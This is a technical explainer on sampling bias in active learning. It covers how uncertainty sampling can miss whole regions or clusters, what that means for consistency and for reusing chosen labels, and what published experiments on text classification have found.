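# Sampling bias in actively chosen training labels, and their reuse by other models

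## How a learner chooses which examples to have labelled

In active learning, the program that trains a machine-learning model, called the learner, chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label. More commonly, people label a random sample and the learner uses that. Active learning is attractive when examples are easy to collect but take a lot of work to label. Recorded speech is a standard case. Settles (2010) reports in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that marking every individual sound in one minute of speech takes nearly seven hours.

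### Examples, rules and error

An example is one item of the kind the model sorts, such as an email, a headline or the description of a molecule. Its label is the right answer for that item, such as spam or not spam, and an unlabelled example is one that nobody has labelled yet. A classifier is a rule that gives a label to every possible example. The decision boundary is where the classifier switches from one label to another. If the classifier sorts patients into feverish and not feverish by temperature, the boundary is a single temperature. With two measurements per patient, it is a line or curve on a graph of the two.

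Each kind of model can express only some rules, and the set of those rules is its hypothesis class. For a model that splits a line at one point, the class is the set of thresholds, with one rule for each possible split. For a linear model in the plane, it is the set of straight lines that divide the plane. Training selects a rule from this class to fit the labels. If the true rule lies outside the class, extra labels can at best lead to the rule in the class with the smallest error, which will be above zero.

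Error here means error on the population, the full range of examples on which people will use the model, each counted as often as it turns up. For a classifier $h$ it is

$$\mathrm{err}(h) = P[h(X) \neq Y],$$

the probability that $h$ gives the wrong label to an example $X$ from the population whose correct label is $Y$. A random sample consists of examples drawn without preference from that population. The share of a random sample that a fixed rule gets wrong is therefore a fair estimate of its error, which is one reason why random samples are the baseline for active learning. In the formal set-up of *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), the first labelled examples, the unlabelled stock and the final test examples all come from one population. Only the examples that the learner picks in between arrive by a different route.

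### The loop

In the most widely used form of active learning the learner starts with a pool, the stock of unlabelled examples from which it will pick. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, gives a scheme to which most methods conform:

1. Draw a few examples from the pool at random and have a person label them. These form the seed set.
2. Fit a classifier to all the labels collected so far.
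3. Score every unlabelled example in the pool by how much its label seems likely to help.
4. Ask the person for the label of the top-scoring example. This request is a query.
5. Add the answer to the labelled set and go back to step 2, until the budget for labels runs out.

The methods differ mainly in step 3. Uncertainty sampling gives the top score to the example the current model is least sure about. Lewis and Gale (1994) introduced it for classifying text in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. Many alternatives have appeared since, but it remains the usual choice. In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing and found that it was the most common strategy in the 33 real annotation projects since 2020 that respondents described.

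Retraining a model after every new label is slow, so learners often request labels in batches. Lewis and Gale selected four headlines per round. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) used a small pretrained language model as the classifier. They selected 100 documents per round for ten rounds and retrained from the same pretrained starting point each time.

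The other departure is that the seed set is often not random. If one text in 1,000 belongs to the class of interest, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing none, and a classifier cannot learn a class without examples of it. Lewis and Gale therefore began with three known members of the class, and Silcock and Löwe with 100 documents, 50 of which were members. Somebody has to find these members first, typically by keyword search, and the search will favour some kinds of member over others.

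### Three scores for uncertainty

Suppose the classifier gives each label a probability, written $p_1, p_2, p_3, \dots$ from highest to lowest. For example, it might give a news item 0.5 for politics, 0.3 for business and 0.2 for sport.

Least confidence looks only at the best guess:

$$1 - p_1 = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5.$$

This is the chance, by the classifier's own estimate, that its best guess is wrong. The learner queries the example with the largest value.

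Margin compares the two leading labels:

$$p_1 - p_2 = 0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2.$$

A small margin means a close race, so here the learner queries the example with the smallest value.

Entropy, a measure of spread from information theory, takes in all the labels:

$$-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k = 0.5 + 0.521 + 0.464 \approx 1.49 \text{ bits},$$

or 1.03 with natural logarithms. The learner queries the largest value. With three labels the maximum is 1.58 bits, which occurs when all three are equally likely.

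The three scores can rank items differently. Suppose a second item has probabilities 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. Least confidence gives both items 0.5, so they tie. Margin ranks the second item higher because its top two probabilities differ by only 0.05. Entropy ranks the first higher because the second item's third label is almost ruled out, which brings its entropy down to 1.23 bits. Settles reports that comparisons of the three on real tasks have had mixed results, and suggests entropy when the aim is good probabilities and the other two, especially margin, when the aim is few mistakes. All three are still used, and *TypiCore* (2026), which deals with time series, lists exactly these as its uncertainty-based methods.

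With only two labels, the uncertainty scores all pick the same example, the one whose probability is closest to 0.5 and which is therefore nearest the decision boundary. For models that produce no probabilities, such as support vector machines, the learner can use distance from the boundary directly. An example to which the current model gives a probability of 0.99 goes to the bottom of the list, even if that confidence is unwarranted.

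### Twenty labels in place of a million

The classic argument for letting a learner choose its examples uses a threshold on a line. Points below some unknown value $w$ are labelled −, and points at or above $w$ are labelled +. The learner must find a threshold whose error on the population is at most $\varepsilon$.

In a random sample of $n$ labelled points, the threshold $w$ lies between the highest point labelled − and the lowest point labelled +. That gap contains on the order of $1/n$ of the population, and any threshold inside it fits the labels equally well. The learner therefore needs about $1/\varepsilon$ labels to reduce its error to $\varepsilon$.

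An active learner can instead draw $1/\varepsilon$ *unlabelled* points and sort them. Their hidden labels must form a run of − followed by a run of +, so the learner only has to find the switch. It queries the median point first. If the answer is +, every point above it must also be +, so the switch lies in the lower half and the learner next queries the 25th percentile. If the answer is −, it queries the 75th. Each answer halves the number of places where the switch could be (and with it the version space, the set of rules still compatible with the labels), so the search ends after about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries. An error of one in a million takes $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20$ labels, compared with about a million for random sampling. Reducing the error by another factor of 1,000 takes ten more labels. The computer still has to handle all the unlabelled points, but a person has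 to label very few of them.

Uncertainty sampling carries out this search automatically if the points are evenly spread and the classifier puts its threshold halfway between the nearest − and the nearest +, because the unlabelled point closest to the boundary is then in the middle of the remaining stretch. Dasgupta calls it "a tantalizing possibility" that something like binary search might work for richer hypothesis classes.

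Savings on real tasks are less dramatic and harder to interpret. In one task that Settles describes, a classifier separating baseball posts from hockey posts reached 81% accuracy with 30 chosen labels and 73% with 30 random ones. Lewis and Gale report a much bigger effect for classifiers trained on ten rare categories of newswire headline. In most cases, fewer than 1,000 chosen labels did as well as 100,000 or more random ones, and the largest reduction was about 500-fold. Part of this effect comes from a weak baseline. In six of the ten categories, the classifier trained on 999 headlines beat the one trained on all 319,463, which should not happen if the training method makes good use of data. Lewis and Gale suspected that the cause was their way of selecting words as features.

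At Google Ads, Krause and Chang (2025, *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*) replaced about 100,000 training labels with fewer than 500, choosing pairs of similar ads that an initial model had labelled differently. On the easier of two tasks, the larger of their two models improved from 0.36 to 0.56 in agreement with experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The smaller model stayed about level, at 0.24 and 0.25. But the larger set of labels came from crowd workers and the smaller set from experts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing the examples. The test examples also came from the same selection process, so the scores measure agreement on confusable ads and are weak evidence about ads in general.

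### What the saving depends on

Binary search works because of three assumptions, and each of them carries weight.

When the line has only one boundary between + and − labels, a learner can find it by binary search. Suppose instead that the label is + on a short stretch in the middle of the line, holding 1% of the population, and − everywhere else. Until a query lands inside the stretch, every answer is −, which doesn't show the learner which direction to search. Finding the stretch by random queries takes about 100 of them on average, and only then can two binary searches locate its ends. A learner that has seen only − labels also cannot tell whether the stretch doesn't exist or hasn't been found yet. Hanneke (2011) points out in *Activized Learning* that, more generally, finding a good rule can take far fewer labels than confirming that it is good.

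The learner assumes that its hypothesis class, here the set of threshold rules, contains the true rule. After the first answer it skips half the points because, if the true rule is a threshold, that answer determines their labels. If the true rule is not a threshold, the learner may have some of those labels wrong, and it no longer checks them.

This search assumes that the answers are correct. Suppose the true threshold is at the 30th percentile, and the person labelling the examples mistakenly answers − to the first query, at the median. The learner then searches only the upper half. Every later answer is correctly +, so the search converges on the 50th percentile, and the resulting classifier mislabels the 20% of examples between the two thresholds.

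Active learning can still save labels when these conditions are loosened. Hanneke proves that if the answers are correct and the class contains the rule, a method for random samples can be converted into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels. This holds for every nontrivial rule and every population, provided the class has limited flexibility, but the savings need not be exponential. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Hajiaghayi, 2026) studies decision trees, which sort examples by a sequence of yes-or-no tests. It obtains exponential savings, like those of binary search, when no path through the tree tests the same feature twice and the data have a regular, grid-like structure, and these savings are lost if either condition is dropped.

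When even the best rule in the class has some error $\nu$, the bounds in Dasgupta's survey allow savings like those of binary search only while $\nu$ is small compared with the target precision. Beyond that point, the number of labels needed is about $\nu$ times the number needed without active selection. If the best possible error is 5%, the learner would need roughly one label in place of twenty, which is useful but a much smaller saving than binary search's twenty labels in place of a million.

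Unless stated otherwise, the person's answers in what follows are correct, and the rule behind them stays fixed while the learner asks.

### Two questions about the chosen labels

Even when every label is correct, the examples labelled through active learning differ from the population, which is called sampling bias. A random seed set resembles the population, but each later example was chosen because an intermediate model was unsure about it. When Romberg and colleagues asked why active learning had been less effective in real projects, 15% of respondents named sampling bias, and the same share said that the data and the model had become dependent on each other.

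The labels a learner chooses may not represent the concept the person has in mind. Dasgupta constructs a case with four groups of points on a line in which the learner never queries one of the groups, however long it runs. Something similar can happen with current language models. Silcock and Löwe started a learner from a seed set whose hate-speech examples all targeted Muslims. After 1,000 further labels chosen by least confidence, the model caught 2% of the hate speech against other religious groups, compared with 17% when the labels were chosen at random. On a news-topic task, though, the same method found far more of the omitted topic than random sampling did.

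The other question is whether the labels are useful for training any model apart from the one that chose them. In *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, van Tulder and Loog (2022) call the model that guides the choice of examples the selector, and the model later trained on the resulting labels the consumer. The two often differ. The final model may be too slow to retrain after every query, so a smaller one is used to select examples. A team may settle on a model only after collecting the data, or the labels may have cost so much that they must be reused for purposes not yet known. Labelled data also tend to stay in use longer than models do, as Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2019) point out in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*. Labels are reusable by a different consumer if it performs at least as well when trained on them as on a random sample of the same size.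 This is a modest standard, because a consumer that falls short of it would have been better off if the examples had been picked at random.

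## How querying near the boundary misses whole regions

Uncertainty sampling gathers labels around the current decision boundary and very few anywhere else. If the correct label also changes elsewhere, the learner may never query a point that would reveal it. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives a small example with four groups of points on a line. Dasgupta repeats the example in a later survey.

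### Four groups on a line

The groups hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the population, with the points evenly spread inside each group. The hypothesis class is the set of thresholds, so every rule labels the points below some value − and the rest +. Giving the groups positions makes the steps easier to check, and this layout reproduces the errors that Dasgupta and Hsu report:

| Group | Position | Share | True label | Threshold at 1.25 | Threshold at 5 |
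|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1 | 45% | − | right | right |
| B | 1.5 to 2 | 5% | + | right | wrong |
| C | 3 to 7 | 5% | − below 5, + from 5 up | wrong below 5 | right |
| D | 9 to 10 | 45% | + | right | right |

A threshold in the gap between A and B, such as 1.25, misclassifies only the lower half of C, which is 2.5% of the population. No threshold does better. A threshold at 5 classifies all of C correctly but misclassifies all of B, so its error is 5%.

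Suppose the seed set contains only points from A and D, which is quite likely because those two groups hold 90% of the population. As before, the learner puts its threshold halfway between the highest point labelled − and the lowest point labelled +, then queries the unlabelled point closest to that threshold.

1. The highest − in the seed is at 0.8 and the lowest + is at 9.4, so the threshold starts at 5.1, inside C.
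2. The learner queries a point at 5.1. The answer is +, and the threshold moves to 2.95, halfway between 0.8 and 5.1.
3. This is in the gap between B and C, just short of C. The closest unlabelled point is the bottom of C, at 3, and the answer there is −.
4. The threshold now has to lie between 3 and 5.1. The learner queries points near 4.05, 4.58 and 4.84, which are all −, and each answer halves the remaining stretch. The threshold converges on 5.

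From step 3 onwards, the nearest known − and + points are both in C, so the threshold and every query stay inside C. The learner labels all of B as − and never queries a point there. Any other seed with points from both A and D only leads to the same result within a few queries.

The spacing does matter, though. If C ran only from 4.5 to 5.5 and B from 2.5 to 3.5, the move to 2.95 in step 2 would put the threshold inside B. The next query would then find a +, and the learner would reach the best threshold. In that layout, the learner reaches B if the first query returns a + and never does if it returns a −. Over random seeds, each happens about half the time.

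### More labels do not help

A learning method is consistent if its error approaches the smallest error in the hypothesis class as the number of labels grows without limit. If $h_n$ is the classifier after $n$ labels and $h^*$ is the best rule in the class, this means

$$\mathrm{err}(h_n) \to \mathrm{err}(h^*).$$

In the four-group example $\mathrm{err}(h_n)$ goes to 5% while $\mathrm{err}(h^*)$ is 2.5%, so the method is inconsistent. (The word does not mean that the classifier contradicts its labels. It agrees with every one of them.)

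Random sampling is consistent here if the learner picks the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes on its labels. A random sample of 500 contains about 25 points from B and 12 or 13 from the lower half of C. The threshold at 1.25 therefore makes fewer mistakes than the one at 5 in more than 95% of such samples.

The claim about infinitely many labels assumes an infinite supply of points in C, but a real pool is finite. With 10,000 points in the pool, C has 500, and the active learner labels all of them, working outwards from 5, before it labels any in B. The first + from B doesn't move the threshold, because lowering it to 1.25 would fix one mistake and create 250 new ones, now that every − in C is labelled. The learner needs more than 250 labels from B before the better threshold makes fewer mistakes on the labelled points. It therefore reaches that threshold after about 750 labels, compared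 with 500 or fewer for the random sample. With a budget of 200, it would have stopped at 5% error.

### How often a seed misses a group

A random label falls outside B with probability 0.95, so a seed of $n$ random labels misses B with probability $0.95^n$. This probability is 60% for 10 labels and 36% for 20, and it first drops below 5% at 59 labels.

For a group that makes up a share $q$ of the population, keeping the same 5% risk takes a seed of roughly $3/q$ labels. A group of 1% needs about 300 labels and a group of 0.1% about 3,000, at which point the seed may use more labels than active learning would have saved. The risk also grows with the number of groups. If a population contains ten separate groups of 5% each, a seed of 59 misses at least one of them about 40% of the time. Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse for data with many features, because there are more places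 where such a group can go unnoticed.

Including a point from B in the seed may not be enough either. Suppose the seed has one point from B and two from the lower half of C. The threshold at 5 makes one mistake on these labels and the threshold at 1.25 makes two, so the learner starts near C. Its queries then add more − labels from C, each of which counts against the better threshold, 1.25. B outweighs the lower half of C by two to one in the population, but this seed happens to reverse that ratio. Further random labels would tend to correct the imbalance, but the learner's queries increase it.

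### Which ingredients the trap needs

Four features of the example could each cause the failure: the learner relies on a single fitted model, it chooses queries only one step ahead, its hypothesis class is too simple for the true rule, and its seed was unlucky. Changing them one at a time shows that two of the four are not necessary for the failure to occur.

The learner can miss a region even when its hypothesis class contains the true rule. No threshold can be right about both B and C, so suppose the learner may instead use rules made of several intervals, and fits the one with the fewest boundaries that agrees with its labels. The class now contains the true rule, which has three boundaries, and the best possible error is zero. With a seed from A and D, a single boundary still fits every label, so the learner makes the same queries as before and ends with the same 5% error. The gap between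 its error and the best possible error has doubled. Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009), in *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, describe a similar case with three clusters in a row and a classifier that can learn several boundaries. If the seed contains only the left and middle clusters, the learner settles the boundary between them and ignores the right-hand cluster.

A richer class lets the learner gain more from a good seed. A threshold learner can do no better than 2.5% error, whereas the interval learner can get everything right if its seed contains points from A, B, D and the lower half of C. A small seed can easily lack some of these points. About a quarter of the time, a seed of 59 labels has none from B or none from the lower half of C. If it lacks only the lower half of C, the learner misses that region instead.

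The threshold class does no harm when the true rule really is a threshold, as binary search assumes.

A learner can miss a region even if it does not choose its queries greedily. Attenberg, Melville and colleagues explain in *Selective Data Acquisition for Machine Learning* that learners usually take whichever query looks best at the moment because finding the best whole set of queries is computationally intractable. But planning ahead would not help a learner that assumes the rule is a threshold. For such a learner, binary search is already an excellent plan, and it starts at the median of the population, which falls exactly between B and C. If the median point is the top of B, the answer + sends the search down to the best threshold. If it is the bottom of C, the answer − sends the search up, and the learner never queries B. Planning could help a learner that gave some weight to rules with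 more boundaries, but a query in B would still seem of little use on its own, because the model already predicts that the answer will be −.

Trusting a single model matters much more. After a seed from A and D, every threshold between 0.8 and 9.4 fits the labels. Those below 1.5 label B + and those above 2 label it −, so the seed labels don't determine B's label, and only the choice of the middle threshold does. Dasgupta points out that a learner would not overlook B at this stage if it kept the whole version space (every threshold that fits the labels) and queried where those thresholds disagree. It can still go wrong one query later, because a single − at 3 eliminates every threshold below 3, and all the remaining ones label B −. Since no threshold fits this population perfectly, the learner also has to keep rules that make a few mistakes, as the more careful of the algorithms in Dasgupta's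 survey does.

Query by committee, which trains several models and queries where they disagree, is a weaker version of the same idea. If all the members learn from the same labels, they can easily miss the same regions. Laws (2013), in *Effective Active Learning for Complex Natural Language Processing Tasks*, tried a committee of ten decision trees on coreference, the task of deciding which phrases in a text refer to the same thing. Only 1.5% of about 1.7 million candidate pairs were matches. Ordinary uncertainty sampling did no better than random choice. The committee made selection more stable, but Laws found this was not enough and added a rule for labelling groups of neighbouring pairs together.

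The remaining factor is the seed. In most cases, the learner would have avoided the trap if a few points from B had entered the labelled set, either in the seed or by chance later. The trap therefore requires a region missing from the early labels and a learner that is still confident about that region. A simple hypothesis class and greedy selection can make the trap worse, but it can occur without them.

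### Why the learner's confidence does not reveal the error

Since the learner queries where it is least sure, one might hope that it would sooner or later become unsure about B. In the example the opposite happens. Suppose the classifier is a logistic model, which turns distance from the boundary into a probability:

$$P(+ \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x-5)}}.$$

The constant $k$ sets how steeply the probability rises at the boundary. In the middle of B, at $x = 1.75$, $k = 1$ gives the label − a probability of 96%. As labels accumulate on both sides of 5 and separate cleanly, the fitted curve gets steeper. At $k = 2$ the probability is 99.85%, and at $k = 4$ it is 99.9998%. The learner now assigns − a probability close to 1 in B without having any labels from that region. The formula assumes there is only one boundary and uses B's distance from it, with no term for how much evidence the learner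 has nearby.

Tomanek and colleagues measured this in a real classifier trained to find the names of cancers and people in text. They mixed newswire with biomedical abstracts so that cancer terms were common and people's names were rare, making up about 2,000 of 344,000 words and punctuation marks. The 20 seed sentences contained neither. The learner ignored people's names for more than 4,000 labels when it chose single words, and for almost 30,000 words when it chose whole sentences. Throughout this period, its average margin on the people's names still in the pool was high, meaning that it was confidently wrong about them. If labeling had stopped then, the classifier would have done reasonably well on cancers but would not have learned people's names at all.

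The classifier eventually discovered the people's names by accident. It queried a few of them because it had low confidence about whether they were cancer terms. Their labels lowered its confidence about similar words, which led to more queries, and its score on people's names rose sharply. This kind of accidental discovery depends on the missing class resembling something near a known boundary. Discovery can also happen when the missing class appears alongside a known one. In the unmixed biomedical texts, the rare kind of name often shared a sentence with the common kind, so choosing whole sentences largely avoided the delay.

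Checking the classifier against its own labelled data does not help much. In the four-group example, all the labelled points come from A, C and D, where the threshold at 5 is right. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the labelled set and tests on the rest, would estimate the error as close to zero when it is really 5%. Attenberg, Melville and colleagues warn that estimates from actively chosen data can in the worst case be arbitrarily inaccurate. A separate random test sample of 100 points would expose the problem, since it would contain about five points from B and has less than a 1% chance of containing none. But it requires another 100 labels, which reduces the savings that active selection is meant to provide.

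*Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* reports an experiment in which a simulated expert labels 200 documents, ten at a time. Uncertainty sampling reached a top F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.912, against 0.831 for random choice. But the random labels gave an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of how good the classifier was. For a team deciding whether a classifier is ready to use, that estimate may matter more than a higher F1 score.

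*Performance thresholding in practical text classification* (Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen, 2006) studies the case of a company that has many categories to learn, some of them too hard for its classifier, and wants to deploy only those that reach a minimum standard. The bias in actively chosen training sets makes it hard to tell which categories these are. The paper presents evidence that no general and efficient method exists for reducing the bias and identifying the categories the classifier has learned, though it also describes situations in which active learning succeeds anyway.

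### Missed clusters in news stories

The same paper named the missed cluster effect. It reports that about a third of the relevant documents in a Reuters news collection were in missed clusters after 100 rounds of active learning, a figure that Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007) repeat in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*. The effect typically produces high precision (the share of accepted documents that belong to the category) and low recall (the share of the category that the classifier finds). A classifier that has learned one cluster thoroughly but overlooked two others will accept few documents wrongly and miss most of those that belong to the category.

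In a 2007 experiment, Velipasaoglu and colleagues split about 400,000 Reuters stories evenly into a pool and a test set. They reported results for each of 43 categories, which ranged from 0.004% to 47% of stories. For each category, they trained a linear support vector machine, starting from five random members and five random non-members, and ran 200 rounds of uncertainty sampling. A seed with only five members can miss parts of a varied category. A cluster that holds a tenth of the members is absent from the seed 59% of the time, and one that holds a third is absent 13% of the time.

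Precision was higher than recall in 38 of the 43 categories. In 14 of them, precision was above 80% while recall was below 50%. One had 84% precision and 23% recall.

Low recall alone does not prove that the learner missed a cluster. Several of these categories have only a few members in the pool, and a classifier with few positive examples tends to label too few stories as relevant, even if those examples are well chosen. GVIO, a category that covers wars, provides better evidence. A classifier trained on every label in the pool reached a recall of 77%, so the category was learnable, but the active learner had reached only 54% after 200 rounds. To look for the missing stories, Velipasaoglu and colleagues picked ten terms characteristic of the labelled set after 50 rounds and retrieved the unlabelled stories that contained any of them. Relevant stories were about 15 times as common in this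 subset as in the pool, and the classifier was rejecting most of them. Restricting the queries to such subsets raised recall on GVIO by 28% in relative terms.

Across all 43 categories, this change raised recall by an average of only 5.1%, again in relative terms. It made no difference for the rarest categories, perhaps because there was little to find, and slightly hurt the three most common ones. The gains were among categories covering between 0.04% and 4.3% of the stories. That pattern fits the idea that clusters are missed only in categories large enough to have several parts and rare enough for a small sample to skip some of them, although the experiment did not identify the clusters directly.

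### Rare classes and concepts in scattered pieces

In *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (2009), Attenberg and Provost worked on training classifiers to detect pages where advertisers do not want their ads to appear, such as those with pornography or hate speech. They did this at an advertising-safety company, where the share of objectionable pages could be from one in 10,000 to one in ten million. A version of the study appeared in 2010 as *Why label when you can search?*

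Their experiments used six text collections with milder imbalances, from 20 to 200 ordinary items for each item of interest. Two came from the company and covered adult content and weapons, three came from a web directory, and one came from online discussion posts. They compared four ways of getting training examples for a logistic model: random choice, uncertainty sampling, a committee method designed to favour the rare class, and "guided learning", in which people search for examples of each class. They simulated the searching by drawing equal numbers at random from the two classes.

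Guided learning did best by a wide margin, measured by the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of the class above a random non-member. It did not look for examples near the boundary, so the main obstacle in these tasks seems to have been finding members of the rare class at all. Uncertainty sampling still usually beat random choice. A learner that misses part of a class can do better than one that has hardly seen the class.

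The discussion posts show what happens when a concept comes in separate pieces, which Attenberg and Provost call disjuncts. The class was science, and the science groups in this collection cover cryptography, electronics, medicine and space, which share little vocabulary. Both uncertainty sampling and the committee improved quickly, plateaued for a long stretch, then jumped. To see why, Attenberg and Provost ranked all the posts after each round of 30 labels by the model's confidence that they were not about science, and tracked the true science posts in the ranking. During the first plateau, whole groups of science posts barely moved. The model confidently rejected them, so the learner reached them only after it had gone through less certain posts that improved it little. Some groups had still not moved on the last plateau, when the overall score looked very good.

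The same thing happened with the finite pool in the four-group example, where the learner reached B only after exhausting C. The committee designed for rare classes had mostly the same problem. According to Attenberg and Provost, its members all failed to recognize much of the rare class, so they tended not to disagree about it.

Attenberg and Provost also varied the imbalance by deleting science pages from one of the web-directory collections until there were 10,000 other pages for each science page. At that ratio, neither random choice nor uncertainty sampling could reliably find a single science page in 10,000 labels. The deletions also left guided learning with fewer science pages to draw on. They note that this would not happen on the web, so the comparison, if anything, understates guided learning's advantage.

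Evidence is mixed on whether spreading the queries more widely helps. Romberg (2023) compared query strategies on six text data sets and found that uncertainty sampling was better at selecting minority classes than diversity sampling, which aims for examples that differ from one another. A good F1 score did not guarantee that the learner had found every class, so a project that needs full coverage has to measure it separately. Laws adds that, according to later work by Attenberg and Provost, even methods designed to balance exploring with refining the boundary may fail on difficult concepts.

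Searching also has practical difficulties, starting with cost. On the discussion posts, guided learning and uncertainty sampling gave about equal value when finding an example cost eight times as much as labelling one. In the company's experience, paid online workers could find several hundred pages of a rare class at about twice the cost of labelling, well below that break-even point, but the price presumably rises once they have found the easy ones. Attenberg and Provost observe that most active-learning researchers assume, without saying so, a seed set with enough examples of each class. When the class is rare, that seed set has to come from something other than random labelling, and they ask why a project should not simply keep using the process that supplied it.

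The simulation drew members of the class at random, whereas a person with a search engine finds the kinds of page that come to mind and that the engine ranks highly. Real searching may therefore return some parts of a concept many times and others never, and Attenberg and Provost acknowledge that this could make their results too optimistic. Automatic filters, such as lists of suspicious phrases, can reduce the imbalance by orders of magnitude, but in their experience these filters distort the sample more than human searchers do. If the same filter also selects the test data, the test lacks the kinds of page the filter excludes, so the classifier's score does not measure its performance on them.

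## When the skewed sample helps the model that chose it

Lewis and Gale's classifiers often did better when trained on a small chosen sample than on all the labels. This may have been due to their features, but the same thing has happened with other models. Schohn and Cohn reported in 2000 that a support vector machine trained on a well-chosen subset beat one trained on all the data. In *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, Mussmann and Liang (2018) give a general explanation for both these successes and the missed regions.

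### What the learner is really minimising

The error $\mathrm{err}(h)$ is the average of the zero-one loss, which charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Training programs rarely minimise it directly. On a finite sample, a small shift of the boundary usually changes no labels at all, so the count of mistakes gives no hint about which way to move. Programs minimise a convex surrogate instead, a smooth bowl-shaped function with no false bottoms. For logistic models this is the logistic loss

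$$\psi(yS) = \log(1 + e^{-yS}),$$

where $y$ is the correct label, written as $+1$ or $-1$, and $S$ is the model's score, which is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other.

The logistic loss is 0.69 for a point on the boundary, 10 for a point on the wrong side with a score of 10, and 20 for one with a score of 20, although each point on the wrong side is only one mistake. A logistic model trained on a random sample may therefore shift its boundary to reduce the loss on a few distant points that it still misclassifies, and make more mistakes near the boundary.

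Gradient descent lowers a function's value by repeatedly taking small steps in the steepest downhill direction. The stochastic version estimates that direction from randomly drawn examples, so each step is right only on average. Preconditioning multiplies the step by a matrix, which can change its length and direction. If the matrix is positive definite, the step still goes downhill.

Adding one label and refitting the model amounts to a step of this kind. The old parameters $\theta_{t-1}$ minimised the old total loss, so the slope of that total is zero there and only the new example $z_t$ contributes any slope. Solving for the new parameters gives

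$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_t, \theta_{t-1}),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the new example and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the new total loss, taken at a point between the old and new parameters. If $z_t$ is a random example, the average slope is that of the logistic loss over the whole population.

Uncertainty sampling picks $z_t$ at the boundary, which changes the average. The threshold on a line shows why. Let $f(w)$ be the density of the population at the threshold $w$, and $\eta(w)$ the share of points there whose correct label is +. Raising the threshold slightly changes the predictions for the points at $w$ from + to −, so

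$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{err}}{dw} = f(w)\,[2\eta(w) - 1].$$

Points anywhere else have no effect. Now suppose the learner queries a point at $w$. With probability $\eta(w)$ the answer is +, which pushes the threshold down, and otherwise it is −, which pushes it up about equally hard. The average push is proportional to $-[2\eta(w)-1]$, which is downhill on the error itself. Mussmann and Liang prove the general version:

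$$E[\nabla \ell(z_t, \theta)] \to \frac{-\psi'(0)}{b(\theta)}\,\nabla \mathrm{err}(\theta),$$

where $b(\theta)$ is the density of the population at the boundary. For the logistic loss $\psi'(0)$ is $-\tfrac12$, so the factor in front is positive. The result holds in the limit where the learner has so many unlabelled points to choose from that it can always find one on the boundary. To show that the refitted model also moves downhill on average, they need enough regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) and an error that is not already almost flat.

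### Better than all the data, or much worse

People care about the error, but unlike the logistic loss, it can have several local minima. In the four-group example, the threshold at 5 has an error of 5%. Lowering the threshold through C raises the error to 7.5%. The error stays there across the gap and falls to 2.5% only after the threshold has passed through B. A learner that starts at 5 and takes only small steps that reduce the error therefore misses the region because it is stuck in a local minimum.

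Mussmann and Liang illustrate both outcomes with four clusters of points in a plane. Four straight lines are local minima, each misclassifying one cluster, with errors just over 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. A logistic model trained on random labels ends at 18% error. Uncertainty sampling can end at any of the four lines, depending on the two points it starts from, and only the line with just over 10% error beats random sampling.

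They also ran the method on 25 real data sets of 10,000 examples each, starting with random seeds of 2 to 7,000 labels. Some runs ended with a lower error than a model trained on all the training data, but for most data sets the average run did worse at most seed sizes. Larger seeds reduced both the average error and its spread. The learner could pick the same example repeatedly, because otherwise it would have ended up labelling everything, so these runs do not quite reflect normal practice.

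The possible gain depends on a mismatch between the model and the data. If the true label probabilities have the form that a logistic model assumes, the parameters that minimise the logistic loss also minimise the error. Uncertainty sampling may still reach those parameters with fewer labels, but it cannot lower the error further.

The result also depends on how the model uses its labels. Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Consistency of Uncertainty Sampling in Deep Active Learning*, studied a classifier that estimates the average position of each of two classes on a line and puts its boundary halfway between them. Every query at the boundary pulls one of the averages inwards. If the classes overlap, an average can cross the best boundary. A learner that can always query exactly at its own boundary can then never recover. In 10,000 simulated runs, uncertainty sampling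 beat random sampling when the classes were separate. When they overlapped, it was slightly better for the first few labels and worse after that. Under Mussmann and Liang's argument, a logistic model should not get stuck in this way, because the error has only one minimum. Penzel and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain weak performance in deep networks, but they did not test any.

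### Little visible bias in large text collections

The most favourable evidence comes from *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (Prabhu, Dognin and Singh, 2019), which reports 2,304 experiments on eight text collections of 120,000 to 3.6 million items, including news stories and product reviews. The paper compares its main selector, a small, fast neural classifier called FastText.zip, with naive Bayes, an older method based on word counts. In the standard set-up, the learner requested labels over 39 rounds for about 10% or 20% of the collection.

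FastText's choices were spread almost evenly over the classes and depended little on the seed. On a collection of Chinese news, two runs from different seeds shared 78% of their chosen examples, compared with 81% for two runs from the same seed and less than 1% for random choice. With Naive Bayes, the overlap between seeds was 80% or more on some collections but about 15% on others, and in some settings its choices did worse than random sampling.

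Prabhu and colleagues then checked whether the skew was useful. The boundary of a support vector machine depends only on its support vectors, the training points nearest the boundary or on the wrong side of it, so a learner that had labelled just these points could reproduce the boundary. On four collections, the examples chosen by FastText included 45% to 86% of the support vectors of a machine trained on all the data, compared with 9% to 21% for randomly chosen examples. However, the machine took its features from a fully trained FastText model, so it was not independent of FastText.

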